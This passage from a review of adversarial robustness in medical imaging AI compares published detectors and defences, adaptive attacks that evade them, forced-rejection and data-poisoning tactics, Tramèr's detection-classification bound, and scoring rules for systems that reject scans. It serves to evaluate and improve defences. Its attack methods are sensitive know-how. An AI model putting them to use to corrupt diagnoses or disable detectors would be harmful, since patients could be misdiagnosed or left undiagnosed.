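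| Defence | Images | No defence, original attack | Defence, original attack | Defence, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian detector | Chest X-ray | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Detector with adversarial training | Chest X-ray | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Detector with adversarial training | Retinal OCT | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Noise removal | Chest X-ray | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
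| Radial basis layers | Chest X-ray | 62.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 |

(OCT, optical coherence tomography, uses light to produce cross-sections of the retina.)

The Gaussian detector's AUC fell from 96.9% to 0. With its threshold set to reject 5% of clean scans, its accuracy on perturbed scans fell to 4%, so it appears to have rejected them slightly less often than clean ones.

For the detector with adversarial training, "accuracy" is defined differently, as 100% minus a measure called adversarial risk, which combines the failures of the detector and the classifier. The fall from 52.1% to 14.1% on retinal scans is therefore a drop in how often the whole system succeeded, not in how often patients got a correct diagnosis.

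The defences that try to diagnose correctly failed too. The ensemble lost all its accuracy, even though its developers had used adversarial training. For the model with radial basis layers, the Dice score, which measures how well the model's lesion outlines overlap the true ones, fell from 83.3% under the original attack to 22.1% on skin images, and from 39.8% to 18.5% on brain MRI.

Levy and colleagues conclude that all five defences provide no security. This is fair for the Gaussian detector, the ensemble and the noise-removal network. The other two still kept between 14% and 23% classification accuracy, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to gradients that were harder to compute. A better attack might remove the remaining accuracy, as with the compressed transformer in the malaria study.

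The results are good evidence that these defences can fail, but a poor basis for ranking them. The group substituted different base networks for the ensemble and the radial basis layers because the original designs performed poorly on the available data. The table also doesn't show how undefended models perform against the stronger attacks. The original attack on the radial basis layers, for example, left even an undefended model with 62.3% accuracy, so part of their drop may come from using a better attack. *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, the published version, calls the work a qualitative study.

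### Claims to withstand an informed attacker

*Medical Aegis* (2021) also criticises existing defences for assuming that attackers won't adjust to them, and presents a defence designed for attackers who do. The system first removes fine detail from the scan. It then uses additional networks to predict the diagnostic model's raw scores, and treats a mismatch between the predicted and actual scores as a sign of attack. The idea is that the model's early layers keep traces of the true diagnosis that are very hard for an attacker to erase.

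The designers of Medical Aegis claim that it is the first medical defence to withstand strong adaptive attacks, and report AUCs between 98.7% and 100% against them. They ran these tests themselves. Some of them had worked on Yao's attack, so they knew how to break detectors, but nobody else seems to have published a test of the system. The 2023 study of hidden attacks was an obvious opportunity to test it, but didn't include it.

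The claim has been neither confirmed nor refuted, but the design also gives reason for caution. Wang's group also used a filter that removes fine detail, and it failed once the attacker included the filter in calculating the attack. The second stage may make up for this, but only a determined attack by outsiders could show that it does. A detector with an AUC of 98.7% can also have a very low detection rate at the thresholds a clinic would use.

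Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska have less support for their claim that nobody could adapt an attack to their noise detector. They criticise an earlier detector, which compares the diagnosis with a second model's, partly because an attacker can target the second model too. But their own detector uses only the diagnostic model, which a white-box attacker already has, and random noise, which anyone can generate.

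### Attackers who know less

Many attackers won't have the model's parameters, which might make hiding the features too difficult. Yao and colleagues tested an attacker who knew only the architecture and had to train a substitute model. They raised the budget to 4/256.

The attack still worked on retinal images. With ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell from 100% to 9.1% and the neural network detector's from 100% to 43.8%. Evading the detectors also reduced the share of attacks that changed the diagnosis, from 83.2% to 68.2%.

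The results on chest X-rays depended on the architecture. With ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell only from 95.4% to 85.9%, and the kernel density detector's fell from 92.6% to 89.4%. With VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the Mahalanobis detector's AUC fell from 89.2% to 8.6%.

An attacker's limited knowledge therefore protects some detectors some of the time, and a hospital can't tell in advance whether its own is one of them. The attacker in these tests also had an advantage many would lack, because the substitute model was trained on the same data as the target. Training the substitute on different patients' images weakened ordinary attacks in Bortsova's tests. It would probably weaken hidden attacks too, since the attacker would know less about what clean features look like.

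By contrast, Levy found that an attacker who knew the design of the noise-removal network but not its parameters still reduced accuracy to 3%.

### Closed hospital networks

Levy and colleagues suggest that hospitals should keep attackers away from the scans rather than try to defeat them with machine learning. They argue that in malware detection or face recognition the attacker usually controls the input from the start, whereas medical images travel through a closed network that a hospital can protect with encryption and regular updates. They also recommend digital signatures, which let software check whether a file has changed since it was signed.

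This is sensible advice, but Mirsky's break-in and the exposed DICOM servers show that these networks are not always closed. By Levy's own figures, more than 500 healthcare organisations reported a breach in 2019, affecting 23.5 million people.

A closed hospital network also doesn't stop people like Finlayson's dishonest dermatologist, who submit the images themselves, and it doesn't protect an insurer that receives images from outside.

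### Making the detector reject good scans

An attacker may instead want the detector to reject scans the model would have diagnosed correctly. This is much easier than evading the detector, because the altered scan only has to look suspicious rather than fool the model and look normal at once.

An attacker who wants the detector to reject images can use an ordinary attack without knowing anything about the detector. In Yao's tests, the Mahalanobis detector rejected 99.5% of the retinal images and all of the X-rays that ordinary BIM had perturbed. The better a detector is at catching ordinary attacks, the more reliably an attacker can cause rejections this way.

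Standard evaluations count each of these rejections as a success. But forced rejections can cancel out the time the model saves in a screening programme and leave patients undiagnosed in a clinic that has to refer them elsewhere.

Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to raise the threshold or switch the detector off. An attacker could force rejections for a few weeks just to bring this about, then send the scans meant to mislead the model.

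Medical imaging researchers do not seem to have published an experiment on forced rejection. However, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) study similar systems in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*. These systems choose between a model and several experts. A component called the rejector scores each of them for a given case and sends the case to the highest scorer. The rejector is trained to balance the errors each would make against the fee for consulting an expert.

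A small perturbation of the input can change these scores. The paper distinguishes between attacks that send a case to anyone but the best choice and attacks that send it to a particular expert. In one hypothetical example, a specialist is paid per case, and an accomplice perturbs the inputs to send that specialist more cases. Attacks can also overload the experts. If the only choices are one model and one radiologist, sending the wrong cases to the model amounts to evasion, and sending the wrong cases to the radiologist amounts to forced rejection.

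Montreuil and colleagues propose SARD, a defence that trains the rejector on the worst perturbed version of each input, much as adversarial training does for a diagnostic model. They prove that the training objective is consistent, which roughly means that a rejector trained close enough to the optimum also allocates cases nearly as well as possible under attack. The proof does not guarantee a correct decision on an individual scan or good performance from a rejector trained on limited data. They also report strong robustness in their experiments, but they had devised the attacks themselves.

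Attackers can also interfere earlier by corrupting data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes work from 2023 in which corrupted training data made a system abstain on many inputs, which reduced its availability and created expensive work for people. Corrupted data could also help an attacker evade a detector. Suppose a developer sets the threshold just below the ten highest scores in a set of clean scans, as in the earlier example. If an attacker has added ten heavily perturbed scans to that set, those scans will have the ten highest scores, and the threshold will rise above the score of every clean scan.

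The organisation that runs the model may be dishonest. *Confidential Guardian* (2025) demonstrates an attack called Mirage, in which an institution lowers its model's confidence for chosen groups of people without reducing accuracy elsewhere. The model then abstains on those groups, and the institution can present this as caution. For example, an insurer could lower its model's confidence for patients whose treatment is expensive.

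The paper's remedy is to look for mismatches between confidence and accuracy. If a model's stated confidence is 60% for a group of patients but 95% of its diagnoses for them are right, its uncertainty is probably artificial. Cryptographic checks are meant to keep the institution from cheating in this comparison. A hospital could run a simpler version itself by having a radiologist diagnose a sample of rejected scans and comparing those diagnoses with the ones the model would have given. If the model was nearly always right, the rejections need an explanation, such as an attacker, a badly set threshold or a new scanner.

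### What a credible adaptive test reports

Researchers now widely accept that detectors need adaptive tests. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on transferring detectors between networks, treats them as a requirement. But "adaptive" covers everything from an attacker who suspects a detector exists to one who has a copy of it. A report should state whether the attacker knew the diagnostic model's parameters, the detector's parameters, the threshold and the training data. If the detector uses random numbers, it should also say whether the attacker could run the detector repeatedly.

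The main result should be the share of perturbed scans that the model misdiagnoses and the detector accepts, at a threshold the developer fixed beforehand on clean scans. This share can't be calculated from the attack's success rate and the detector's AUC. In the limited-knowledge test on retinal images, for example, 68.2% of the attacks changed the diagnosis and the LID detector had an AUC of 68.0%, but we can't tell from these figures how many patients would have received a wrong diagnosis.

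Developers should try several attacks, including at least one aimed at the specific detector, and count a scan as a failure if any of them succeeds. They also have to show that the attacks are strong. They can run the same attacks on the undefended model, where they should nearly always succeed. They can also increase the budget. If an attack doesn't nearly always succeed with a very large budget, it is probably faulty and the detector's good result means little. Developers should also score each scan after saving it in the clinic's file format, because rounding can alter a perturbation of one brightness level.

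The developer should report how many correctly diagnosed clean scans an attacker can make the detector reject, which ordinary detection tests leave out. Measuring this requires a separate attack with its own budget, because the attacker no longer has to change the diagnosis.

Accuracy on accepted scans and the share of scans accepted also matter under attack, because a more robust model can make more mistakes on the scans it accepts. *Learning to Verify* (2026) also considers these two measures together. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) attributes the extra mistakes to training that improves robust accuracy but makes confidence a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

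Suppose model A diagnoses 60 of 100 perturbed scans correctly, and rejecting its 20 least confident answers removes 18 of its 40 errors. That leaves 22 errors among 80 accepted scans, or 27.5%. Model B diagnoses 65 correctly, but rejecting its 20 least confident answers removes only 7 of its 35 errors. That leaves 28 errors among 80 accepted scans, or 35%, even though model B has the higher robust accuracy.

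Levy's group recommend that researchers attack their own defences and publish the results. This is the least designers should do, because they have little reason to keep looking for an attack after the first few fail. Outsiders can continue the search only if they have the code and the trained models. Levy's group asked the designers of the radial basis layers for comment several times, got no reply, and had to test their own reconstruction of the layers.

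## Checking a detection claim against what robust classifiers achieve

A reader who can't attack a detector can still check whether its claimed results are believable. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that any detector that withstands every attack within a budget can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack within half that budget. Researchers have tested robust classifiers more thoroughly than detectors. If a paper's detection results imply a classifier far better than any that has been built, the results are probably wrong.

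### What counts as a failure

For a classifier f that always gives a diagnosis, the robust risk at budget ε is

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Here x is a clean scan, y its correct diagnosis and x̂ a perturbed version. The distance d is usually the largest change to any pixel, and **1** equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A scan counts as a failure if any version of it within the budget gets a wrong diagnosis. Robust accuracy is 1 minus this risk.

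For a system that can also reject a scan, written ⊥, the definition becomes

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \le \epsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) \neq y \;\text{ or }\; f(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big]$$

The system now fails on a scan if it rejects or misdiagnoses the clean version, or if it accepts and misdiagnoses a perturbed version. Suppose it rejects 5 of 100 clean scans and misdiagnoses 4 others, and an attacker can perturb 11 of the remaining 91 so that it accepts and misdiagnoses them. It fails on 20 scans, so its robust accuracy with rejection is 80%. Rejecting a perturbed scan does not count as a failure, but a system that rejected everything would score zero because it would also reject the clean scans.

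### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose a system with a detector has a robust risk with rejection of β at budget ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that handles an incoming scan x̂ in three steps:

1. Run the system on x̂. If it gives a diagnosis, return that diagnosis.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the scans within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the diagnosis for that scan.
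3. If there is no such scan, pick a diagnosis at random.

The new classifier has a robust risk of at most β at budget ε/2. Suppose the original system does not fail on a clean scan x, and an attacker changes x to some x̂ within ε/2. If the system accepts x̂, the diagnosis is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted scan, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x.

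The search may come across a different accepted scan, x′, first. By the triangle inequality, which holds for any distance,

$$d(x, x') \;\le\; d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

So x′ is within ε of x, and the original system correctly diagnoses every scan it accepts within that distance. For example, if a pixel has a clean brightness of 100 and the budget is 8, the attacker can raise it to 104. The search from there covers 100 to 108, which is all within 8 of the original. The classifier is therefore correct wherever the original system did not fail. It is also at least as accurate on clean scans, since it only replaces rejections with diagnoses.

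Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, with clean scans as the valid messages and perturbations as the transmission errors. Suppose a transmitter sends every bit three times, so that 000 and 111 are the only valid messages. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because neither turns one valid message into the other, but it can correct only one. If 000 arrives as 001, the nearest valid message is still 000, but if it arrives as 011, the nearest is 111. In general, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

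The classifier is far too slow to use. Each small photograph in CIFAR-10 consists of 3,072 numbers. If the search can change each number by up to four brightness levels in either direction, the number of candidates has more than 2,900 digits. A gradient-based search is faster but may miss the accepted images, though it could still help someone test the detector. If it starts from an image perturbed by at most ε/2 and finds an accepted image with the wrong label, the tester has an attack that gets past the detector within the full budget of ε.

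Tramèr argues that a record-breaking classifier would be surprising even if it were too computationally demanding to run, because robust classifiers seem to be limited by data rather than computing power. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, but does much worse on new ones. The construction needs no training data beyond what the detector used, and all its extra computation comes after training. This makes a breakthrough through computation alone unlikely, but Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled it out.

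Some known limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. For certain tasks, researchers have proved that any classifier with high clean accuracy must have a robust risk of at least β at budget ε. A detector with equally high clean accuracy must then have a robust risk with rejection of at least β at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, presumably by mistake, since the theorem gives 2ε.)

### Turning a classifier into a detector

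Conversely, a classifier with a robust risk of β at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that accepts the classifier's diagnosis only if every scan within ε/2 of the incoming one would get the same diagnosis. This detector has a robust risk with rejection of at most β at the full budget ε.

Suppose this system accepted a perturbed scan x̂ with a wrong diagnosis. The classifier would have to give the same wrong diagnosis to every scan within ε/2 of x̂, including the one halfway between x̂ and the clean scan x. That halfway scan is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier would not be robust on x.

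This construction lowers clean accuracy, because the system rejects any clean scan close to the boundary between two diagnoses. The system's clean accuracy equals the classifier's robust accuracy. The loss can be large even for the best models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. A detector built from this model for a budget of 16/255 would reject at least 18% of all clean images even though the model labels them correctly.

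A practical version can use a certified classifier, which is paired with a method for proving that its answer stays the same within some distance of an image. The system accepts an image if the proof succeeds and rejects it otherwise. Because such proofs sometimes fail even when the answer is stable, the system rejects more clean images than the exact construction would.

### Fourteen published detectors

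Tramèr illustrates the check with two invented claims about CIFAR-10: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a detector with 90% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255. Most researchers would immediately doubt the classifier claim, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached only about 79% at the time. By the theorem, the detector claim implies an equally robust classifier, even though the detector claim sounds more believable.

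Few detector papers report robust accuracy with rejection. For those that give a detection rate d and a false rejection rate r at the same threshold, Tramèr uses

$$R^{\epsilon}_{\text{adv-det}} \;\le\; r + (1-d) + e$$

where e is the model's error rate on clean images. The sum may count an image twice, for example if the model misdiagnoses it and the detector also rejects it, so the paper's real claim can be even stronger than the formula implies.

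One example is the detector that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. On CIFAR-10, the model mislabelled 5% of clean images, and the detector missed at most 19% of attacks while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. That gives a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56% at a Euclidean distance budget of 4. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of reached only 10% robust accuracy at a budget of 2. The detector's results on handwritten digits were even less plausible, because the budget was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have replaced one digit with another.

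Tramèr examined 14 detectors and concluded that the claims made for 12 of them implied robust classifiers far beyond the state of the art. Those 12 include the original versions of all three measures that medical researchers borrowed: kernel density, LID and Mahalanobis distance. The table shows these three and two others, with accuracy in per cent.

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
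|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (Euclidean) | at least 43 | 36 |
| LID | Handwritten digits | 4.2 (Euclidean) | at least 99 | 72 |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81 | 59 |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (Euclidean) | at least 67 | 54 |
| Statistical test with added noise | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66 | 79 |

"Far beyond" is too strong for some of the 12. The claim for one detector was at least 7%, compared with 5% for the best classifier, and for another it was 98% compared with 94%. But most of the gaps are more than ten percentage points, and several are more than 40.

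Most of these papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, so their figures were not worst-case results. Tramèr treated those figures as worst-case estimates because the papers presented their detectors as robust. Other papers had tried attacks designed for the detector, but those attacks were probably too weak. Researchers later broke many of the 14 detectors.

### Do the claims look more plausible today?

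Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, so some detection claims might now look more reasonable. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the best CIFAR-10 result at 8/255 from about 71% to 74% with a larger model and 300 million synthetic training images. The 75.28% on Bunzel's list comes from a model that uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that filters out small variations in a model's features after training. These results are from settings that allow extra data, unlike the 79% at 4/255 in Tramèr's example, which has no equally recent replacement.

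The Mahalanobis claim still fails the check. It implies a classifier with at least 81% robust accuracy at 10/255. Such a classifier would be at least as accurate at the smaller budget of 8/255, where the best classifier on Bunzel's list reaches 75.28%.

On ImageNet, the 30 models on Bunzel's list average 46.7% robust accuracy at 4/255. The best models in the *MeanSparse* paper reach 61.8% under PGD with 50 steps, although they would probably do worse under AutoAttack. One of the 14 detectors was claimed to reach at least 76% on ImageNet at 10/255. That implies a classifier with at least 76% robust accuracy at 5/255, so this claim also remains implausible.

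Further gains on CIFAR-10 may be slow. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to results from models of many sizes and predicted that robust accuracy at 8/255 would level off at about 90%. They also showed people perturbed images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would be about 90% too, because the attack had changed the other 10% of images so much that the original labels no longer fitted. A detector whose robust accuracy with rejection exceeds 90% at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier that matches the labels more often than people do. The human study was small, though, and the 90% limit doesn't carry over to medical scans with much smaller perturbations.

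### Certified detectors

Certified results are a better test of the theorem's prediction because they do not depend on how hard anyone tried to attack. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr compared a certified classifier from 2020 with a certified detector that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published in 2021.

| Detector's budget | Certified accuracy with rejection | Classifier's budget | Certified robust accuracy |
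|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 4/255 | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 8/255 | 33% |

As the theorem predicts, the detector can handle perturbations twice as large as the classifier can, with almost the same accuracy. It also runs efficiently, without the enormous search.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) explains how Sheikholeslami's group trained it. They added an "abstain" class to the ordinary labels and trained one network to do both jobs. For a perturbed image, the key part of the loss is

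$$\max_{\delta}\; \min\big(\ell(x+\delta,\, y),\; \ell(x+\delta,\, a)\big)$$

where ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, y the correct label and a the abstain class. The loss is low if the network gives either answer with confidence. Two other terms reward correct labels on perturbed and clean images, since a network trained on this term alone could abstain on everything. To cover all perturbations at once, the training follows the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could take within the budget.

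This match is encouraging, but it involves only one classifier and one detector at two budgets. Tramèr also cautions that the theorem is less informative about certified defences, because unlimited computing power could certainly improve them. With it, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every possible perturbation.

### A medical claim at one brightness level

Medical detector papers often report only an AUC, and Tramèr left such papers out of the survey because an AUC gives no useful bound on the robust risk. If the rates of missed attacks and false rejections sum to at least m at every threshold, the AUC is at most 1 − m²/2. An AUC of 98% therefore guarantees only that the two rates sum to at most 20% at some threshold, and only for the attacks tested. Readers can't tell from the AUC which threshold that is or how the total is split between the two rates.

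The sum has to include false rejections because the proof's search in step 2 is certain to find an accepted scan only if the system accepts the clean one. So a detector that catches every attack but rejects half of all clean scans doesn't yield a good classifier.

Yao's group did report rates at a fixed threshold. On chest X-rays with a budget of 1/256, which is practically the same as 1/255, the kernel density detector caught all the ordinary BIM attacks and rejected 10% of clean scans. The group had already removed the scans that the model misdiagnosed, so we need to assume an error rate. The chest X-ray model by Ma's group misdiagnosed 6% of clean scans. With that figure,

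$$R^{1/255}_{\text{adv-det}} \;\le\; 0.10 + 0 + 0.06 = 0.16$$

If BIM were the worst possible attack, the system would have a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 84% at one brightness level. The theorem would then give a classifier with 84% robust accuracy at half a level. (An ordinary image file with 256 levels can't store a change of half a level, but medical files often have finer levels.)

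This would be a huge improvement over an undefended model, since attacks of about half a level changed 95% of the chest X-ray diagnoses in Yao's tests. But the fair comparison is with an adversarially trained model, and no leaderboard covers medical images at such a small budget. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) trained robust models only at 4/255 and 8/255. In the closest result, the AUC of the kidney cancer model by Ghaffari Laleh's group fell only from 0.954 to 0.932 at about 0.4 of a level. This suggests that 84% may well be achievable at half a level, so the detector passes the check.

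The detector was still easy to evade. When Yao's group hid the features, at least 84% of the X-rays received a wrong diagnosis that the detector accepted, so the true robust accuracy with rejection was at most 16%. Comparing a detection claim with what robust classifiers achieve can give good reason to doubt it, but even a plausible claim needs an adaptive test, especially at the tiny perturbation budgets common in medical studies.

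### What the theorem leaves open

Detection may still be easier to compute than robust classification. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector for a task where every equally good classifier would be too slow to use. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) defines both kinds of defence as an exchange between an attacker and a defender with limited computing resources.

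The theorem also applies only to detectors that withstand every attack within the budget. A detector that catches standard attacks could stop a fraudster who downloads PGD and runs it unchanged, without implying that any kind of robust classifier exists. Its developer should claim only that it catches standard attacks. The proof also does not cover attackers who paste a patch onto an image, if the budget limits the size of the patch. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which fails here because two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one slightly larger patch.

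Another way around the theorem is to let the system adapt to the images it has to label. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) study systems that receive all the unlabelled test images, including the perturbed ones, before labelling any. They combine this approach with Tramèr's method of turning a classifier into a detector. In theory, if the classes are far enough apart, the combination can withstand perturbations three times as large as the same approach without rejection. But the method does not always find a suitable classifier, and a hospital could use it only where scans can wait to be labelled in a batch.

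Their system reached 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The paper compares this with 66.6% for the best classifier then available, but that classifier had to label every perturbed image correctly, while their system also got credit for rejecting one. Part of the gain may come from the more lenient scoring.

### When rejecting a perturbed scan is not a success

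Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object to the same scoring. They tested the system from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* on handwritten digits, allowing changes of up to 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy with rejection of 75.5%. Yet an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the images with changes of 0.02 or less.

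They propose a stricter measure with a number α between 0 and 1. If the perturbation is no larger than αε, the system must give the right answer, and a rejection counts as an error. For larger perturbations, up to ε, a rejection is acceptable. Setting α to 0 gives Tramèr's measure, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary robust accuracy. The digit system scores 75.5% at α = 0 but at most 0.7% at α = 0.05.

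Chen and colleagues also prove a more general version of Tramèr's second theorem. With the best choice of rejection region, a classifier that is robust at budget

$$\epsilon' = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,\epsilon$$

yields a system with rejection that does at least as well on the stricter measure. At α = 0, the classifier has to be robust at only half the budget. At α = 1, it has to be robust at the full budget, so allowing rejection no longer helps.

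*Make Some Noise* (2022) includes a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with PGD at several budgets. The table uses the network's robust accuracy to show how well a system that can reject inputs could perform against perturbations of up to 8/255, given enough computing power for the search.

| When a rejection counts as an error | Budget the classifier must withstand | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
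| Only on clean images | 4/255 | 70.3% |
| On perturbations up to 4/255 as well | 6/255 | 60.6% |
| On all perturbations up to 8/255 | 8/255 | 52.6% |

The top row reasonably approximates a hospital where a radiologist promptly reads every rejected scan. Rejection then raises the share of patients protected from 52.6% to 70.3%, although the system also rejects more clean scans. The bottom row is closer for a clinic whose patients may never reach a specialist, and there the advantage disappears.

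Chen and colleagues assume that rejecting a heavily perturbed image is less serious than rejecting a slightly perturbed one, because heavily perturbed images are harder to classify. This makes less sense in a clinic, where a patient with a collapsed lung waits just as long for a diagnosis whether the attacker changed the X-ray by one brightness level or by eight.

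## Combining detection, robust diagnosis and checks on a scan's origin

A hospital can use both defences in one system, which diagnoses the perturbed scans its model can classify correctly and rejects the others. It can also check whether a file has changed since the scanner produced it, which requires no judgement about the image.

### A detector in front of a robust classifier

*Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* (Li, Pan and Zhu, 2020) describes a system for retinal OCT scans that combines a detector with adversarial training. When the group plotted the features of perturbed scans, many lay far from those of clean scans, but others lay among them. The detector is meant to reject the distant ones, and adversarial training is meant to handle those that the detector can't tell from clean scans.

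Because expert labels are scarce, the model also learns from unlabelled scans:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabelled}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for adversarial training. The second uses the model's own diagnosis of an unlabelled scan in place of an expert's, and trains the model to give the same diagnosis for a perturbed version of the scan. Robustness depends partly on consistency, which a model can learn without an expert's diagnoses. But if the model misdiagnoses the original scan, it learns to repeat that mistake on the perturbed version.

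The group used 4,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled training scans and took λ = 5 from earlier work. If both terms are averages, as the paper writes them, each unlabelled scan counts 20 times as much as a labelled one.

For the detector, the group fitted a mixture of Gaussians for each diagnosis to the second-last layer's features of clean training scans. A mixture adds up several bell curves, so it can fit scans that form more than one cluster. The detector rejects a new scan if its features are too improbable. Otherwise, the last layer gives the diagnosis.

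The 1,000 test scans were divided equally among three eye diseases and normal retinas. They came from the same collection as the training scans, which has 84,495 images of 4,686 patients. The group sampled images at random, so some patients probably had scans in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

Under a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels, the ordinary model diagnosed 11.5% of perturbed scans correctly. Standard adversarial training raised this to 42%, and the semi-supervised version to 86.4%. That is a large gain from 1,000 extra unlabeled scans, and part of it may come from the heavy weight on the second term. When the group doubled ε to 0.01, the semi-supervised model's accuracy fell to 17.5%.

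### What the risk score leaves out

Li and colleagues judged the whole system by its "adversarial risk":

$$R = \frac{\text{clean scans misdiagnosed} + \text{clean scans rejected} + \text{perturbed scans misdiagnosed}}{1{,}000}$$

The first and last terms count only scans that the detector accepts. The test used 1,000 clean scans and a perturbed version of each, so the maximum score is 2.

| Training | ε | Risk without detector | Risk with detector |
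|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.005 | 0.965 | 0.892 |
| **Adversarial** | 0.005 | 0.647 | 0.634 |
| **Semi-supervised adversarial** | 0.005 | 0.223 | 0.215 |
| **Semi-supervised adversarial** | 0.01 | 0.912 | 0.450 |

The detector barely reduced the best model's risk at the smaller budget but halved it at the larger one. The paper presents this as evidence of "striking robustness". However, the score includes no penalty for rejecting a perturbed scan, so a patient left without a diagnosis counts as a complete success.

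The paper doesn't report how many perturbed scans the detector rejected, but its other figures give a minimum. At ε = 0.01, the model without the detector misdiagnosed 825 perturbed scans. Its risk of 0.912 corresponds to 912 errors, so the other 87 were on clean scans. Those 87 still count as errors with the detector, because a clean scan counts as an error whether the system misdiagnoses or rejects it. At most 363 of the 450 errors with the detector are therefore misdiagnosed perturbed scans, so the detector rejected at least 462 of the original 825.

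If rejecting a perturbed scan costs c, the minimum risk with the detector is

$$0.450 + 0.462\,c$$

This gives 0.496 at c = 0.1 and 0.681 at c = 0.5. At c = 1, it gives 0.912, the same as without the detector. The true figure is higher if the detector rejected some of the 175 perturbed scans that the model could diagnose, because each of those rejections adds c without removing an error.

At ε = 0.005, the detector's benefit is much more fragile. The model correctly diagnosed 864 perturbed scans on its own, and the detector could have rejected all of them without affecting the score. The detector removed a net of only eight errors, so even at c = 0.1, the gain disappears if it rejected more than 72 of those 864 scans.

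The paper also reports an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.973 for the detector, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gain. This was measured on 1,000 clean scans and the 136 perturbed scans that fooled the model. Precision is the share of flagged scans that belong to the class the detector is looking for, and recall is the share of that class that it finds. The paper doesn't specify whether that class was perturbed or clean scans. If it was perturbed scans, a suitable threshold should have cut the risk by roughly 0.06 or more, but the actual cut was 0.008. If it was clean scans, random scores would already give an area of about 0.88, which makes 0.973 less impressive.

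All these figures are for attackers who ignored the detector, and Levy's group later got past the system with an attack designed for it.

### Scores that charge for rejection

Chen and colleagues also propose a score in which the penalty for a rejection can vary smoothly. The attacker chooses the most damaging version of each image within the perturbation budget. A wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of ℓ(r), where r is the size of the perturbation. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all images.

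Their stricter measure corresponds to a step, which charges 1 up to a cut-off and nothing beyond it. A smoother choice is a ramp:

$$\ell(r) = \left(1 - \frac{r}{\epsilon}\right)^t$$

With t = 2, rejecting an image costs 0.81 if the perturbation uses a tenth of the budget and 0.25 if it uses half.

The table shows the total robust loss for three systems. The first comes from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. The second rejects low-confidence answers from a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. The third is Chen's method, CPR, applied to a TRADES model. The budgets were 0.3 for handwritten digits and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

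| Images | System | Charge only for rejecting clean images | Charge up to 5% of the budget | Ramp, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits** | Confidence-calibrated | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| | TRADES, low confidence | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| | TRADES, CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 |
| **CIFAR-10** | Confidence-calibrated | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| | TRADES, low confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
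| | TRADES, CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

The choice of penalty for rejecting inputs can change which system ranks first. On digits, CPR ranks first under the first two penalties but does worse than simple confidence-based rejection under the ramp penalty, because CPR tends to reject inputs with larger perturbations and the ramp penalizes those rejections too.

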